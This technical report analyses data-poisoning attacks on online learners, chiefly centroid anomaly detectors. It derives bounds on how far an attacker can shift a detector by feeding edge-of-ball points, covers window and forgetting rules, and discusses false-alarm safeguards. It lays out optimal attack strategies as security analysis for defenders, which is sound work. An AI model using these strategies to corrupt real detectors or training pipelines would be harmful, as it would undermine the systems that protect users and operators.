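# Data-poisoning attacks on online learners that retrain on every new point: worst-case and average-case analyses

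## How does a learner that retrains on every point work, and where can it be poisoned?

An online learner is a machine learning model that keeps training while in use, updating after every new data point or small batch. Usually, a developer instead trains a model once on a collected dataset and then puts it to use. Spam filters, network intrusion detectors and shopping sites that learn from their users' data can all be online learners.

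Data poisoning means supplying or altering training data so that the model learns what an attacker wants. Anyone who can send data to an online learner can attempt it for as long as the learner runs. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, an early paper on the problem, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) pointed out that an online learner changes its predictions by design, which gives an adversary a chance to shape the change, and that a gradual attack may be hard to notice. A benign point is one that comes from the ordinary source, and an attack point is one that the attacker has chosen or altered.

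### Why a system would keep retraining

Learners retrain because the data change. In computer security, for example, network traffic patterns depend strongly on the time of day, and the sequence of system calls on a computer depends on which programs are running (Kloft and Laskov, 2010, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*). A detector trained only once would be liable to raise false alarms as soon as somebody installed new software. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives the newer example of language models that developers fine-tune on feedback from members of the public, some of whom may be hostile.

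When a learner updates continually, the order of the data matters to an attacker. A model fitted to a fixed dataset minimises its error over the whole set, so shuffling the data doesn't change the minimum. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) observe in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* that changing one point in an online learner's stream alters every later version of the model, and that the same effort can have far more effect at one position than at another. The attacker can also watch and react during training, which Bose and colleagues call dynamic poisoning. In static poisoning, the attacker corrupts the dataset before training starts and cannot adjust afterwards.

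### Two update rules

The simplest online learner keeps a running mean. If c is the current mean and x is the new point, the update is

c' = c + (x − c)/n

where n is the number of points behind the mean, counting the new one. The mean moves towards x by 1/n of the distance between them. With n = 100, a point one unit away moves the mean by 0.01.

Most modern models learn by stochastic gradient descent instead. The model has parameters θ, and a loss function ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly those parameters fit a data point z. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the learner takes a small step the other way:

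θ' = θ − η∇ℓ(θ, z)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Bose and colleagues write mean estimation as gradient descent on the squared distance ½‖z − θ‖², plus a penalty on large values of θ. Without the penalty, the gradient is θ − z, so the step becomes θ' = θ + η(z − θ), which is the running mean when η = 1/n.

Other losses respond to data differently. In logistic regression, a standard method for sorting inputs x into two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, one step has length η‖x‖/(1 + exp(y θ·x)). An example that the model already classifies correctly and confidently barely moves it, while a confidently misclassified one moves it by nearly η‖x‖. An attacker can therefore give a point that had almost no influence a large influence just by flipping its label.

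Neither rule limits the damage a single point can do. A point that lies 1,000n units from the running mean moves it by 1,000 units. A learner therefore needs an acceptance rule, a test that each point must pass before the learner trains on it.

### The centroid detector and its loop

An anomaly detector flags inputs that look unlike past ones. The centroid detector, about the simplest kind, stores the mean c of the points it has accepted and a fixed radius r, and flags a new point x if ‖x − c‖ > r. To apply it to web traffic, Kloft and Laskov turned each server request into a point by counting the three-byte sequences in it.

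The same ball determines which points the detector accepts for retraining. In the version that Barreno and colleagues studied, the detector retrains only on points that it has classified as normal. This stops the crude attack with a far-away point, but it also creates a loop, because the current centre determines which points are accepted and those points determine the next centre.

Suppose r = 1 and n = 100, and the attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request A that lies 1.5 units from the centre. Sending A straight away fails. So the attacker sends a harmless-looking point on the line from c to A, exactly at the edge of the ball. It passes. The centre moves 0.01 towards A, and the edge of the ball moves with it, so the next attack point can sit 0.01 further out. Once the centre has moved 0.5 units, A lies on the edge and the detector lets it through. The standard measure of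 progress is the displacement

D = (c_i − c_0)·a / r

where c_0 is the centre before the attack, c_i is the centre after i updates, and a is the unit vector pointing from c_0 to A. In words, D is how far the centre has moved towards the attacker's goal, in radii. This attacker needs D = 0.5.

The loop can also do harm when the ball moves and some benign points fall outside it. The detector stops training on those points, so they no longer pull the centre back towards its old position. Kloft and Laskov first assume this doesn't happen, then deal with it by capping the false-alarm rate.

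The same applies to detectors that aren't balls. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes a detector of traffic floods that retrained every week, after deleting whatever the previous week's model had flagged. The attacker added a little junk traffic in the first week and then increased the amount weekly, by between 1 and 15 per cent depending on the schedule. Faster increases made the detector miss many more floods within a few weeks, while slower ones took much longer but were harder to notice.

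One obvious fix is to keep the filter's test fixed, so that an attacker who knows the rule cannot change it. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) analyses filters of this kind, which measure distance from centroids computed on clean initial data. Such a filter presumably becomes less accurate as the benign data change.

### Infinite memory and fixed windows

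How easily an attacker can exploit the loop depends on how n changes. With an infinite memory, the detector counts every point it has accepted, so n keeps growing and each new point has less weight. The ten-thousandth point has a weight of 1/10,000. Attack points are diluted in the same way, and the number needed grows exponentially with the displacement. Legitimate change is diluted too. Huang and colleagues note that such a model becomes less and less adaptive, which undermines the purpose of retraining.

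With a fixed window, n stays constant and each new point pushes an old one out: c' = c + (x − x_old)/n. Kloft and Laskov consider four choices for what leaves:

- the oldest point
- a random point
- the point nearest to the newcomer
- a copy of the centre itself

The last option, "average-out", is convenient because it gives the running-mean rule with n held constant, and the detector has to store only the centre. No point is ever removed completely, but its weight fades to about 37 per cent of the original after n further points. The window size n is therefore best read as the effective number of points that determine the centre. Since every new point enters with the same weight, the attacker's progress doesn't slow down, and the number of points an attack needs grows only linearly with the displacement.

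In general, a learner cannot follow honest change while refusing malicious change. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study models that train on a sequence of batches, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous model. If the attacker poisons a constant fraction of the batches and shifts their average, the poisoned batches become statistically indistinguishable from legitimate change. They prove that on some problems no learner of this family can then guarantee convergence. Their result concerns batches, not single points, but the centroid detector faces the same difficulty.

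### What the attacker can do, knows and wants

Analyses of poisoning differ mostly in their assumptions about the attacker. The current taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs.

The papers differ in what they let the attacker do. Kloft and Laskov give him "append" permission but no "write" permission, so he can send new points to the server but cannot change those already there. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) allows more. The attacker intercepts each arriving point and may replace it, with a penalty that can grow with the size of the change. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) lets the attacker alter only labels, moving each one from its true value y towards a desired value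 y*. The altered label is (1 − a)y + a y*, so a = 0 changes nothing and a = 1 replaces the label with y*. Larger values of a carry a larger penalty.

The attacker's share of the stream, ν (ε or ρ in some papers), is the fraction of arriving points that are attack points. Under full control, the attacker supplies every point during the attack; under limited control, the rest are benign. Researchers count the share in two ways. Wang and Chaudhuri give the attacker a budget of K points to alter anywhere in the stream. Kloft and Laskov, and Bose and colleagues, make each arriving point an attack point independently with probability ν. A budget lets the attacker place all K points in a row, while random selection scatters them. At ν = 0.05, the chance that ten attack points in a row begin at a given position is about one in ten trillion.

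In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) reserves "poisoning" for attackers who have a budget and pick their targets. He uses "noise" when a coin toss decides whether a change is allowed, even if an adversary then chooses the worst possible change. By that definition, a good part of the theory of poisoning online learners is about noise. This report follows the poisoning papers and calls both cases poisoning.

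Most authors assume that the attacker knows a lot about the learner, citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the exact centre at every moment, and argue that this is realistic because someone who taps the same application sees roughly the same benign traffic. Assumptions about future data differ. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the update rule, the initial model and the data so far, but not the coming points or their distribution. A clairvoyant attacker knows the whole stream in advance, which is unrealistic but useful as an upper limit. A greedy attack ignores everything beyond the next update.

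Attackers' goals range from getting one bad input accepted to causing general damage. Dragging the centroid towards A serves the first goal, and Barreno and colleagues call it a targeted integrity attack. Huang and colleagues describe an attack of the second kind, in which the attacker sends the spam filter SpamBayes messages containing a dictionary's worth of ordinary words. After training on them as spam, the filter starts putting legitimate mail that contains those words in the spam folder, and the user may well switch it off. Timing also varies, and Wang and Chaudhuri separate attackers who care only about the final model from those who want to do harm throughout the stream.

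### Worst case and average case

A worst-case analysis bounds what the best possible attack can achieve when the attacker has full control. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and its current state, and that every arriving point is an attack point, so there are no benign data to average over. The bound covers every attack that respects the acceptance rule, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments cannot replace such a bound, because security concerns what could happen as well as what usually happens.

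An average-case analysis computes the expected result when the benign data are random. In Kloft and Laskov's limited-control model, each new point is either an attack point or a random draw from a benign distribution whose mean is the original centre. The benign points tend to pull the centre back, and the expected displacement has an upper bound that depends on ν.

The word "average" is easy to misread. It describes the benign data and says nothing about the attacker's skill. Kloft and Laskov prove that the best move under limited control is the same as under full control, a point at the edge of the ball in the direction of the target, and their attacker plays it every time the coin allows. In symbols:

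- Worst case: the maximum of D over all permitted attacks.
- Average case: the maximum of E[D] over all attack strategies, where E is the expectation over the benign data and any coin tosses.

Both contain a maximum. Some papers do study weaker attackers, such as greedy ones, but that is a separate choice.

Two things vary independently here, the attacker's reach and the treatment of the benign data:

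| | Benign data absent or taken as given | Benign data treated as random |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker can reach every point** | Barreno and colleagues: every arrival is an attack point | Zhang and colleagues, Margiotta and colleagues: the attacker may alter every arrival, at a cost |
| **Attacker can reach only a share** | Wang and Chaudhuri: at most K changes to a known stream | Kloft and Laskov (limited control), Bose and colleagues: each arrival is an attack point with probability ν |

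Strict worst-case bounds belong in the top left cell, and average-case results belong in the right-hand column. The bottom left cell fits neither label because the attacker searches for the most damaging changes to one particular stream, and the result applies only to that stream.

Even within the right-hand column, results can depend on when the attacker moves. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) distinguishes an oblivious adversary, who can change the distribution but must leave the draws independent, from an adaptive one, who sees the drawn samples and edits them individually. A clairvoyant attacker can choose the best attack for each stream and so achieves E[max D], which is always at least as large as max E[D], the most an attacker can achieve by choosing one attack before seeing the stream.

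A single run can also differ widely from the expected value, and an attacker who can retry needs only one favourable run. Kloft and Laskov therefore bound the variance of the displacement too. A harder problem is that they, like Zhang and colleagues and Bose and colleagues, draw the benign points from one fixed distribution. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but the reason to keep retraining is that the data may change. If the benign distribution drifts, it could move the centre towards the attacker's target or away from it, and these averages do not cover that case.

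## How far can an attacker move the model by supplying every point?

When the attacker supplies every point, benign data have no effect on how the model moves. The best attack on the centroid detector then depends only on the starting centre, the radius and the update rule, and can be worked out exactly from them.

### The best single point

Every point that the detector accepts has the form x = c + b, where c is the centre and b is a step of length at most r. When the detector trains on x, the running mean moves by b/n, and the displacement D grows by

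(b·a)/(nr)

Here b·a is the component of b along a, the direction of the goal A. It can't exceed r, and it reaches r only if b has length r and points at A. So the best attack point is x = c + ra, where the line from the centre to the goal meets the edge of the ball. This point adds 1/n to D. A point on the edge but 60 degrees off that line adds half as much.

Always sending this point is a greedy attack. Kloft and Laskov note that it gives the largest displacement over the whole sequence, both with infinite memory and with the average-out window. Greedy strategies are short-sighted in many problems, but this one works because the size of the next step depends on how many points the mean is computed from, not on where the centre is or how it got there. Taking a smaller step now therefore never makes a larger one possible later.

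### A detector that never discards a point

The problem first came up in work on email viruses. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, recounts that he and his colleagues had built a virus detector without considering that malicious data might contaminate its training set. To study the danger, he replaced the detector's first stage with something easier to analyse, a ball of fixed radius around a mean. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, credit the first analysis to Nelson's 2005 master's thesis and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Anthony Joseph. Barreno and colleagues also set out the result in 2006.

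The detector keeps every point it has accepted and retrains in T rounds. Between rounds the ball does not move, and the attacker can send any number of points. An online learner that updates after every point is the special case with one point per round.

Let M_t be the number of points behind the mean after round t. In each round the attacker puts all his new points at the best spot, one radius ahead of the centre. The new points make up a fraction 1 − M_{t−1}/M_t of the data, so the centre moves by that fraction of a radius. Adding up the rounds gives

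D = T − (M_0/M_1 + M_1/M_2 + … + M_{T−1}/M_T)

The attacker wants to minimize the sum of the ratios in the bracket. Their product is M_0/M_T however he spreads his points, because the other terms cancel. Positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. So the best schedule enlarges the dataset by the same factor in every round, which makes each batch bigger than the one before.

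Barreno and colleagues first treat a ball that has a position but no data behind it. A single attack point on the edge then moves the centre by a full radius, and T − 1 ratios remain, with a product of 1/M, where M is the total number of attack points. Making them equal and solving for M gives the minimum effort:

M ≥ ((T−1)/(T−D))^(T−1)

To move the centre by three radii, the attacker needs at least 27 points if the detector retrains four times and at least about 10 if it retrains ten times. As the number of retrainings T grows, this lower bound falls towards e^(D−1), where D is the distance moved in radii. For D = 3, that limit is about 7.4 points.

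These numbers are tiny because the detector started with nothing. For D ≤ 1 the bound is no use at all, since one point is enough, and Barreno and colleagues point out that this range matters because the goal may well lie close to the edge. Any real detector has trained on something before the attack. With n initial points (they write N), the same argument has T ratios whose product is n/(n + M), and it leads to

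M ≥ n(1 − D/T)^(−T) − n ≥ n(e^D − 1)

The effort is now a multiple of n, and it grows exponentially with D. The middle expression also puts a price on haste. For n = 1,000 and D = 3:

| Retraining rounds | Minimum number of attack points |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | impossible |
| 4 | 255,000 |
| 10 | 34,401 |
| 100 | 20,029 |
| no limit | 19,086 |

An attacker always needs more than three rounds to move the centre three radii, because a single batch moves it less than one radius. Every point in a batch must lie inside the current ball, and the new centre is the average of those points and the earlier ones. With n = 1,000, a batch of 10,000 attack points moves the centre by 10,000/11,000, or 0.91 radii, and a batch of a million moves it 0.999 radii. If the attacker sends 10,000 points one at a time, the centre moves about 2.4 radii, because the ball moves after each point and the next point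 can lie farther out.

A large opening batch also makes the rest of the attack harder, because its points stay in the mean. The attacker's later points then have to shift a mean that includes his own earlier points as well as the benign ones. The batches in the best schedule therefore start small.

Nelson shows that the allocation problem is equivalent to stacking blocks at the edge of a cliff so that the pile extends as far past the edge as possible. In the well-known version of this puzzle, where the blocks are identical, the overhang has no limit but grows only with the logarithm of the number of blocks.

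### The same attack on a fixed window

Kloft and Laskov reach the logarithm more directly by letting the detector retrain after every point. With infinite memory, the k-th attack point arrives when the mean already has n + k − 1 points behind it, and it adds 1/(n + k) to D. After i attack points,

D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The inequality holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i. Solving for i gives i ≥ n(e^D − 1), which is Nelson and Joseph's bound again. The bound is nearly exact. For n = 1,000 and D = 3, an attacker who sends one point at a time needs about ten more points than the bound.

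Now keep n constant with the average-out rule, which discards a copy of the centre. Every attack point adds 1/n, the thousandth as much as the first, so

D = i/n

The best attack achieves this bound exactly, so the attacker needs nD points to reach a displacement of D. If the learner uses a constant learning rate η in place of 1/n, with the same update and acceptance rule, the best attack reaches a displacement of D = ηi after i points.

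Kloft and Laskov conclude that a detector with this property cannot count as secure, and "exponential versus linear" does sound damning. But the size of the difference depends heavily on how far away the goal is. In their web traffic, the exploits (inputs that make a vulnerable program run harmful code) lay just outside the ball. The nearest of 20 classes, an overflow attack on a program called ALT-N WebAdmin, was 0.058 radii from the edge, and the furthest, an attack on Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server, was about 0.18. For n = 1,000:

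| Displacement the attacker needs (D) | Infinite memory: n(e^D − 1) | Fixed window: nD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | 60 | 58 |
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |

To reach the furthest of these 20 exploits, an attacker needs 17 more points if the learner remembers everything than if it forgets old points. To reach a goal three radii away, the attacker needs over 16,000 more. For small D, e^D − 1 is roughly D + D²/2, and the second term is the whole advantage of infinite memory. Forgetting therefore weakens security mainly against distant goals, and none of these exploits was distant.

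The table starts both detectors with 1,000 points, which somewhat favors the fixed window. A detector with infinite memory keeps accumulating benign points as long as nobody attacks it. Once it has a million, an attacker needs about 197,000 points to move it by the same 0.18, but still needs only 180 to move the detector with a window of 1,000. This protection comes from the number of points, so a fixed window of a million would give nearly the same protection against a nearby goal. The choice of n therefore matters more here than the choice between finite and infinite memory.

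### Does it matter which point the detector discards?

Average-out is only one way to keep n constant, and another rule might be harder to exploit.

When the detector discards a random point, the expected step is the same as with average-out, because the average position of a randomly chosen stored point is the centre. Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected displacement over the detector's random choices is again i/n. A single run may go somewhat faster or slower.

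Discarding the oldest point, the most obvious way to run a window, doesn't help either. The attacker knows which point will leave next whatever he sends, so his best move is still to place his point on the edge. Kloft and Laskov treat this rule as essentially equivalent to average-out and apply the same pessimistic result to it, but the centre moves faster than with average-out. During the first n steps, the departing points are the original benign ones, which lie around the old centre and so, on average, behind the current one. Removing them also moves the mean forward, and by more as the attack proceeds. With n = 1,000, the update rule implies that a displacement of 0.18 takes about 166 attack points instead of 180, and a displacement of 3 takes about 1,670 instead of 3,000. In the long run the centre moves about twice as fast as with average-out.

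Nearest-out, which replaces the stored point closest to the new one, looks more promising. If the attacker places a point on the edge of the ball, the point it replaces was probably near the edge too, so the mean hardly moves. The rule also preserves the variety of the stored data, because similar attack points mostly replace one another.

To attack this learner, Kloft and Laskov divide the space into cells, one around each stored point, so that a new point replaces the stored point whose cell it lands in. In each cell, the attacker finds the position inside the ball that is furthest ahead of the stored point in the direction of A. This is usually a corner of the cell. The attacker then compares the n candidates and sends the best one.

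As the ball moves, a cell can end up completely outside it. No acceptable new point can then replace the point in that cell, so the old point stays in the window forever and holds the centre back. The attacker has to replace such a point before its cell leaves the ball, even when another move would gain more at that moment.

How well this works depends on the size of the cells, which is where the number of dimensions comes in. Kloft and Laskov offer a rough calculation. Suppose that each cell is a small ball of radius s and that n of them fill the detector's ball of radius r. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d, so r^d ≈ n s^d, and

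s ≈ r / n^(1/d)

One attack point moves a stored point forward by about s, and so moves the centre by s/n. The attack is 1/n^(1/d) times as fast as it is against average-out. For n = 100, this ratio is 0.1 in 2 dimensions, 0.56 in 8 and 0.95 in 100. A hundred points lie close together on a plane but far apart in 100 dimensions, where the nearest one may be almost a whole radius away. Replacing it is then about as good for the attacker as replacing the centre.

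Small balls don't fill a large one without gaps, so this is only a heuristic. The result for nearest-out also differs in kind from the results for the other rules, because Kloft and Laskov could optimise only one step at a time and had to measure the outcome by simulation. They show that at least one attack works, but a better sequence of moves might be faster, so their measured speed is not a proven upper limit.

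### The simulation and the test on web traffic

The simulation used 100 starting points drawn from a Gaussian distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions. The radius was set so that the detector would reject about one benign point in a thousand. The attack ran for 500 steps in a random direction, and the results were averaged over ten runs. After 500 steps, theory allows a displacement of at most ln 6, or about 1.8 radii, with infinite memory and exactly 5 radii with average-out.

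Against nearest-out, the displacement grew linearly at every dimension plotted. In low dimensions it was comparable to the infinite-memory limit, so the rule offers some protection there. The slope rose roughly with the logarithm of the dimension, and in high dimensions the attack moved the centre even faster than with average-out. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, a shorter account of the same work, say only that it approaches the average-out level. The packing calculation never gives a speed above 1, so it underestimates the attack. One likely reason is that the attacker picks the roomiest cell each time, while the calculation assumes a typical one.

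Adding dimensions beyond the number of stored points makes no further difference. Kloft and Laskov prove that an optimal attack point exists in the space spanned by the stored points and the attack direction, which has at most n + 1 dimensions. Counts of three-byte sequences in the web traffic have 256³ dimensions, or nearly 17 million, but about 250 directions, still plenty for the attacker, captured 99 per cent of the variation in a sample of 1,000 requests.

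The traffic came from ten days of requests recorded at a Fraunhofer research institute. In each trial, the detector started with 250 benign requests and used the nearest-out rule, which Kloft and Laskov chose because trivial methods defeat the other rules. They took one example from each of the 20 exploit classes and ran the poisoning attack until the detector accepted that example.

All 20 attacks succeeded. The attacker had to overwrite 2 to 35 per cent of the initial points (5 to about 88 requests). Progress was roughly linear, at about half the average-out speed. In theory, the attacks should have reached nearly the full speed with so many effective dimensions. Kloft and Laskov attribute the shortfall to approximations in turning ideal attack points into real requests. A more skilful attacker might therefore need fewer requests.

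The test is good evidence that the attack is practical, but much weaker evidence about the shape of the curve. The exploits lay so close to the ball that every attack ended early, and over that range the logarithmic curve for infinite memory is also almost straight. The evidence for linear growth over longer distances comes from the proofs and the simulation with artificial data.

### What the bound assumes

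These results assume an attacker about as strong as the acceptance rule permits. He knows the detector's exact state and can produce any point inside the ball, although with real data an ideal attack point may not correspond to any valid request. Kloft and Laskov accept this overestimate because they think underestimating an attacker would be the real mistake. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) takes the same position on attackers' capabilities in general, and describes erring on the high side as common practice in computer security.

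Other assumptions favour the defender. The analysis assumes that the initial data are clean and the radius never changes. If the detector also learned its radius from incoming data, the attacker could poison that too, and none of these formulas covers that case. The bound also assumes a single goal chosen in advance. An attacker who would accept any of the 20 exploits can target the nearest, which takes 58 points with n = 1,000 and average-out.

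The most pessimistic assumption is that the attacker has full control of the training data. Barreno and colleagues (2010) remark that it is hard to see how a learner could learn anything useful under that condition. Nelson regards his bound as a positive result because it shows that a mean with a long memory is hard to shift, but he calls the assumption of full control unrealistic. Kloft and Laskov call it "too pessimistic" because a deployed detector would normally keep receiving ordinary traffic during the attack.

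The assumption that the attacker supplies every point becomes less realistic the longer the attack takes. On a busy website, nobody could supply every request for long. On a server that gets a few visitors an hour, an attacker could plausibly send 88 requests in the few minutes between one visitor and the next. An attack that needs 19,000 points leaves far more time for benign points to arrive and move the centre back.

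## How far can the attacker move it when benign data keep arriving?

When benign data keep arriving, the attacker's points move the detector's centre towards his target, and the benign points pull it partly back. Kloft and Laskov's limited-control model, in which each arriving point is independently an attack point with probability ν, lets us calculate where the two effects balance. The detector uses average-out, and we assume for now that it accepts every benign point, however far the centre has moved.

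### The balance point

Measure distances in radii, along the line from the original centre to the attacker's goal. The best attack point lies one radius ahead of the current centre, so it adds 1/n to the displacement D wherever the centre happens to be. A benign point lies, on average, at the original centre. That is D radii behind the current one, so a benign point takes away D/n on average. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

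E(D') = E(D) + ν/n − (1−ν)E(D)/n = (1 − (1−ν)/n) E(D) + ν/n

where D' is the displacement after the next arrival. Starting from zero, the expected displacement after i arrivals is

E(D_i) = (1 − (1 − (1−ν)/n)^i) · ν/(1−ν)

Here i counts all arrivals, benign ones included. The first factor climbs towards 1 without reaching it, so the expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1−ν).

The displacement has a ceiling because the attacker's push is constant while the benign pull grows with the displacement. With ν = 0.2, four benign points arrive for every attack point. At D = 0.25, each benign point pulls the centre back a quarter as far as the attack point pushes it forward, so together they cancel its push and the centre stops advancing. Continuing the attack then only maintains the displacement. At ν = 1 there is no benign pull, and the displacement grows linearly, as in the full-control case.

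When benign points keep arriving, forgetting old data helps the defender, because the attacker's earlier points also drop out of the window and he has to replace them. Under full control, a fixed window was a weakness because later attack points carried as much weight as earlier ones.

Kloft and Laskov regard this as a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound for infinite memory, since an attack on a goal beyond the ceiling fails "even with infinite effort". This is true on average, but a single attack can exceed the ceiling.

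### How far a single attack can stray from the average

To control the spread between runs, Kloft and Laskov prove a bound on the variance:

Var(D_i) ≤ (a_i − b_i)(ν/(1−ν))² + (ν² + 1 − b_i)/((2n−1)(1−ν)²)

where a_i = (1 − (1−ν)/n)^i and b_i = (1 − (1−ν)(2 − 1/n)/n)^i. Both a_i and b_i shrink to zero as the attack goes on, which removes the first term. What remains is roughly proportional to 1/n, so with a large window, long attacks all end up near the expected value. In the middle of an attack the bound is loose. Its first term peaks when the expected displacement is at half its ceiling, and a larger window does nothing to lower that peak.

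For a window of 1,000 and ν = 0.05, the bound allows a standard deviation of up to 0.024 late in the attack, against a ceiling of 0.053. That sounds alarming, but it allows for benign points that are spread out as widely as possible. The same recursion also yields the exact variance once the displacement has settled. Kloft and Laskov don't work it out, but it comes to

(ν/(1−ν)² + s²)/(2n−1)

where s is the standard deviation of the benign points along the attack direction, in radii. In high-dimensional data s is probably small, because the spread is divided among many directions. With s = 0.1, the standard deviation of D is about 0.006, or a tenth of the ceiling.

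The displacement therefore fluctuates around the ceiling and is above it about half the time. An attacker who needs slightly more than the ceiling can wait for random fluctuations to push the displacement that far. If the fluctuations are roughly Gaussian, an attacker with a 5 per cent share should see the displacement reach 0.07, three standard deviations above the ceiling, after between 50,000 and 100,000 arrivals. With a window of 100,000, the standard deviation is ten times smaller, and the displacement would practically never reach 0.07.

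Kloft and Laskov checked their formula with a two-dimensional simulation, using ν = 0.05, benign points spread uniformly over the unit circle and 500,000 arrivals. The average of ten runs followed the predicted curve closely. But they used a window of 100,000, where the fluctuations almost vanish, so close agreement was to be expected. A window of 1,000 would have been a harder test of what one attacker can achieve.

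### Window size sets the speed

The window size n does not appear in ν/(1−ν). A short argument, which is not in Kloft and Laskov's paper, explains why. Once the centre has settled, it must equal the average of the points that arrive. A share ν of them lie at D + 1, and the rest average out at 0. Therefore

D = ν(D + 1), which gives D = ν/(1−ν)

This result does not depend on how many points the detector stores. It should hold for the oldest-out rule, and for infinite memory too, provided the attack lasts long enough for the centre to settle.

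With infinite memory that takes a long time. The k-th arrival has a weight of 1/(n+k), so it shrinks the expected gap between the displacement and the ceiling by a factor of 1 − (1−ν)/(n+k). Multiplying these factors together leaves a fraction of about (n/(n+i))^(1−ν) of the gap after i arrivals. With a fixed window, the fraction left is about e^(−(1−ν)i/n), which falls much faster. For ν = 0.05, the same calculation gives the number of arrivals that the attacker needs to bring the expected displacement to a given part of the ceiling:

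| Detector | 50% of the ceiling | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window of 1,000 | 730 | 3,150 | 4,850 |
| Fixed window of 10,000 | 7,300 | 31,500 | 48,500 |
| Infinite memory, starting with 1,000 points | 1,070 | 22,400 | 126,000 |

Infinite memory hardly slows the attacker over the first half of the distance to the ceiling, because the dataset has only about doubled by then, but it makes the last few per cent very slow. If an exploit lies well below the ceiling, a long window or infinite memory will only delay the attack.

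The ceiling may not hold for nearest-out. Kloft and Laskov leave this rule out of this part of the analysis for simplicity, reasoning that it differs from average-out only by a constant, but they found that under full control. When benign points arrive as well, each one replaces the stored point nearest to it, which will usually be another benign point. The attacker's points at the edge could then stay in the window much longer than under average-out, and the benign traffic would pull the centre back less.

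### What a fixed acceptance rule would change

The ceiling can also be written as a sum:

ν/(1−ν) = ν + ν² + ν³ + …

The first term is the displacement the attacker would achieve if the acceptance ball stayed fixed. The later terms arise because the ball follows the centre each time the learner retrains. When the centre moves by ν, the ball does too, so later attack points can lie ν further out, which adds ν² to the displacement, and so on.

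A defender could break the loop by keeping the acceptance test centred on c_0 permanently, while the centre that flags suspicious inputs goes on learning. Kloft and Laskov do not analyse this design, but their model covers it with one change. The best attack point is now always c_0 + ra, at a fixed distance of one radius from the original centre, so

E(D') = (1 − 1/n) E(D) + ν/n

and the ceiling drops to ν.

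| Attacker's share | Ceiling if the acceptance ball moves | Ceiling if it stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 15% | 0.176 | 0.150 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100% | none | 1 |

The fixed test helps greatly against an attacker who dominates the stream, because even full control cannot move the centre by more than one radius, but it does almost nothing against an attacker with a small share. It seems a poor choice for a busy site where no attacker could plausibly exceed a few per cent of the stream, since a fixed test cannot follow legitimate change.

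### When the detector starts to reject benign points

Suppose a benign point lies 0.95 radii from the original centre, on the side away from the attacker's goal. Once the centre has moved 0.06 radii towards the goal, that point is 1.01 radii away and the detector rejects it. The detector rejects points like this one first, and they are the ones that pull the centre back hardest. The benign points it still accepts are then closer to the attacker's goal on average, and the attacker's effective share of the training data rises. If this continued far enough, the detector would reject every benign point and the attacker would have full control.

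Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard based on the false-positive rate, the fraction of benign points that the detector rejects. If this rate exceeds a limit α, they treat the attack as having failed, and the operator loads a safe earlier state. In their 2010 preprint, the detector also stops updating for a while. In the prose and the proof, the detector learns only while it rejects at most α of the benign points, but both the preprint and the 2012 journal version print the formal condition with the inequality reversed, as "at least α".

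With this safeguard, the expected displacement obeys

E(D_i) ≤ (ν + α(1−ν)) / ((1−ν)(1−α))

The proof adjusts the original recursion in two places. Rejecting at most a fraction α of the benign points weakens their pull by at most that fraction. The loss of those points can also tilt the remaining benign ones towards the goal, but by at most α radii, because every benign point lies within one radius of the original centre and together they average zero. Putting both into the recursion gives

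E(D') ≤ (1 − (1−ν)(1−α)/n) E(D) + (ν + α(1−ν))/n

and the bound is its balance point.

The bound can be written more simply as ν'/(1−ν'), where ν' = ν + α(1−ν) is the fraction of arrivals that would be either attack points or rejected benign points if the detector rejected exactly a fraction α of the benign ones. This is the old ceiling, with each rejected benign point counted as if the attacker had sent it.

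For ν = 0.05 and α = 0.005, this raises the ceiling from 0.053 to 0.058. With α = 0.05, the ceiling would be 0.108, about twice the original. The safeguard guarantees very little unless the limit is small compared with the attacker's share.

The proof also requires the benign data to be symmetric along the attack direction, so that resetting the centre cannot itself help the attacker. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that this symmetry can fail after a nonlinear transformation of the data, although they report that the bounds were still sharp in practice. They analyse only an attacker who chooses the greedy point every time. A more patient attacker would stop just before triggering the alarm, because he would lose all his progress if it went off. The inequality should cover him as well, since no accepted attack point can add more than 1/n.

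Measuring the false-positive rate takes a lot of data when the limit is this low. Kloft and Laskov suggest caching the incoming points, for example for 24 hours, and training on them only once the estimate is reliable. Their web server received about 14,500 requests a day. At that volume, a daily estimate of a 0.5 per cent rate would have a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points, which is precise enough. A server with less traffic would need to cache points for longer, so its detector would adapt more slowly.

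The operator also has to know which alarms are false. If he counts every rejected point as a false alarm, an attacker can stop the detector from learning by sending obvious junk. Kloft and Laskov mention junk that causes false alarms as a known type of attack, but do not analyze it.

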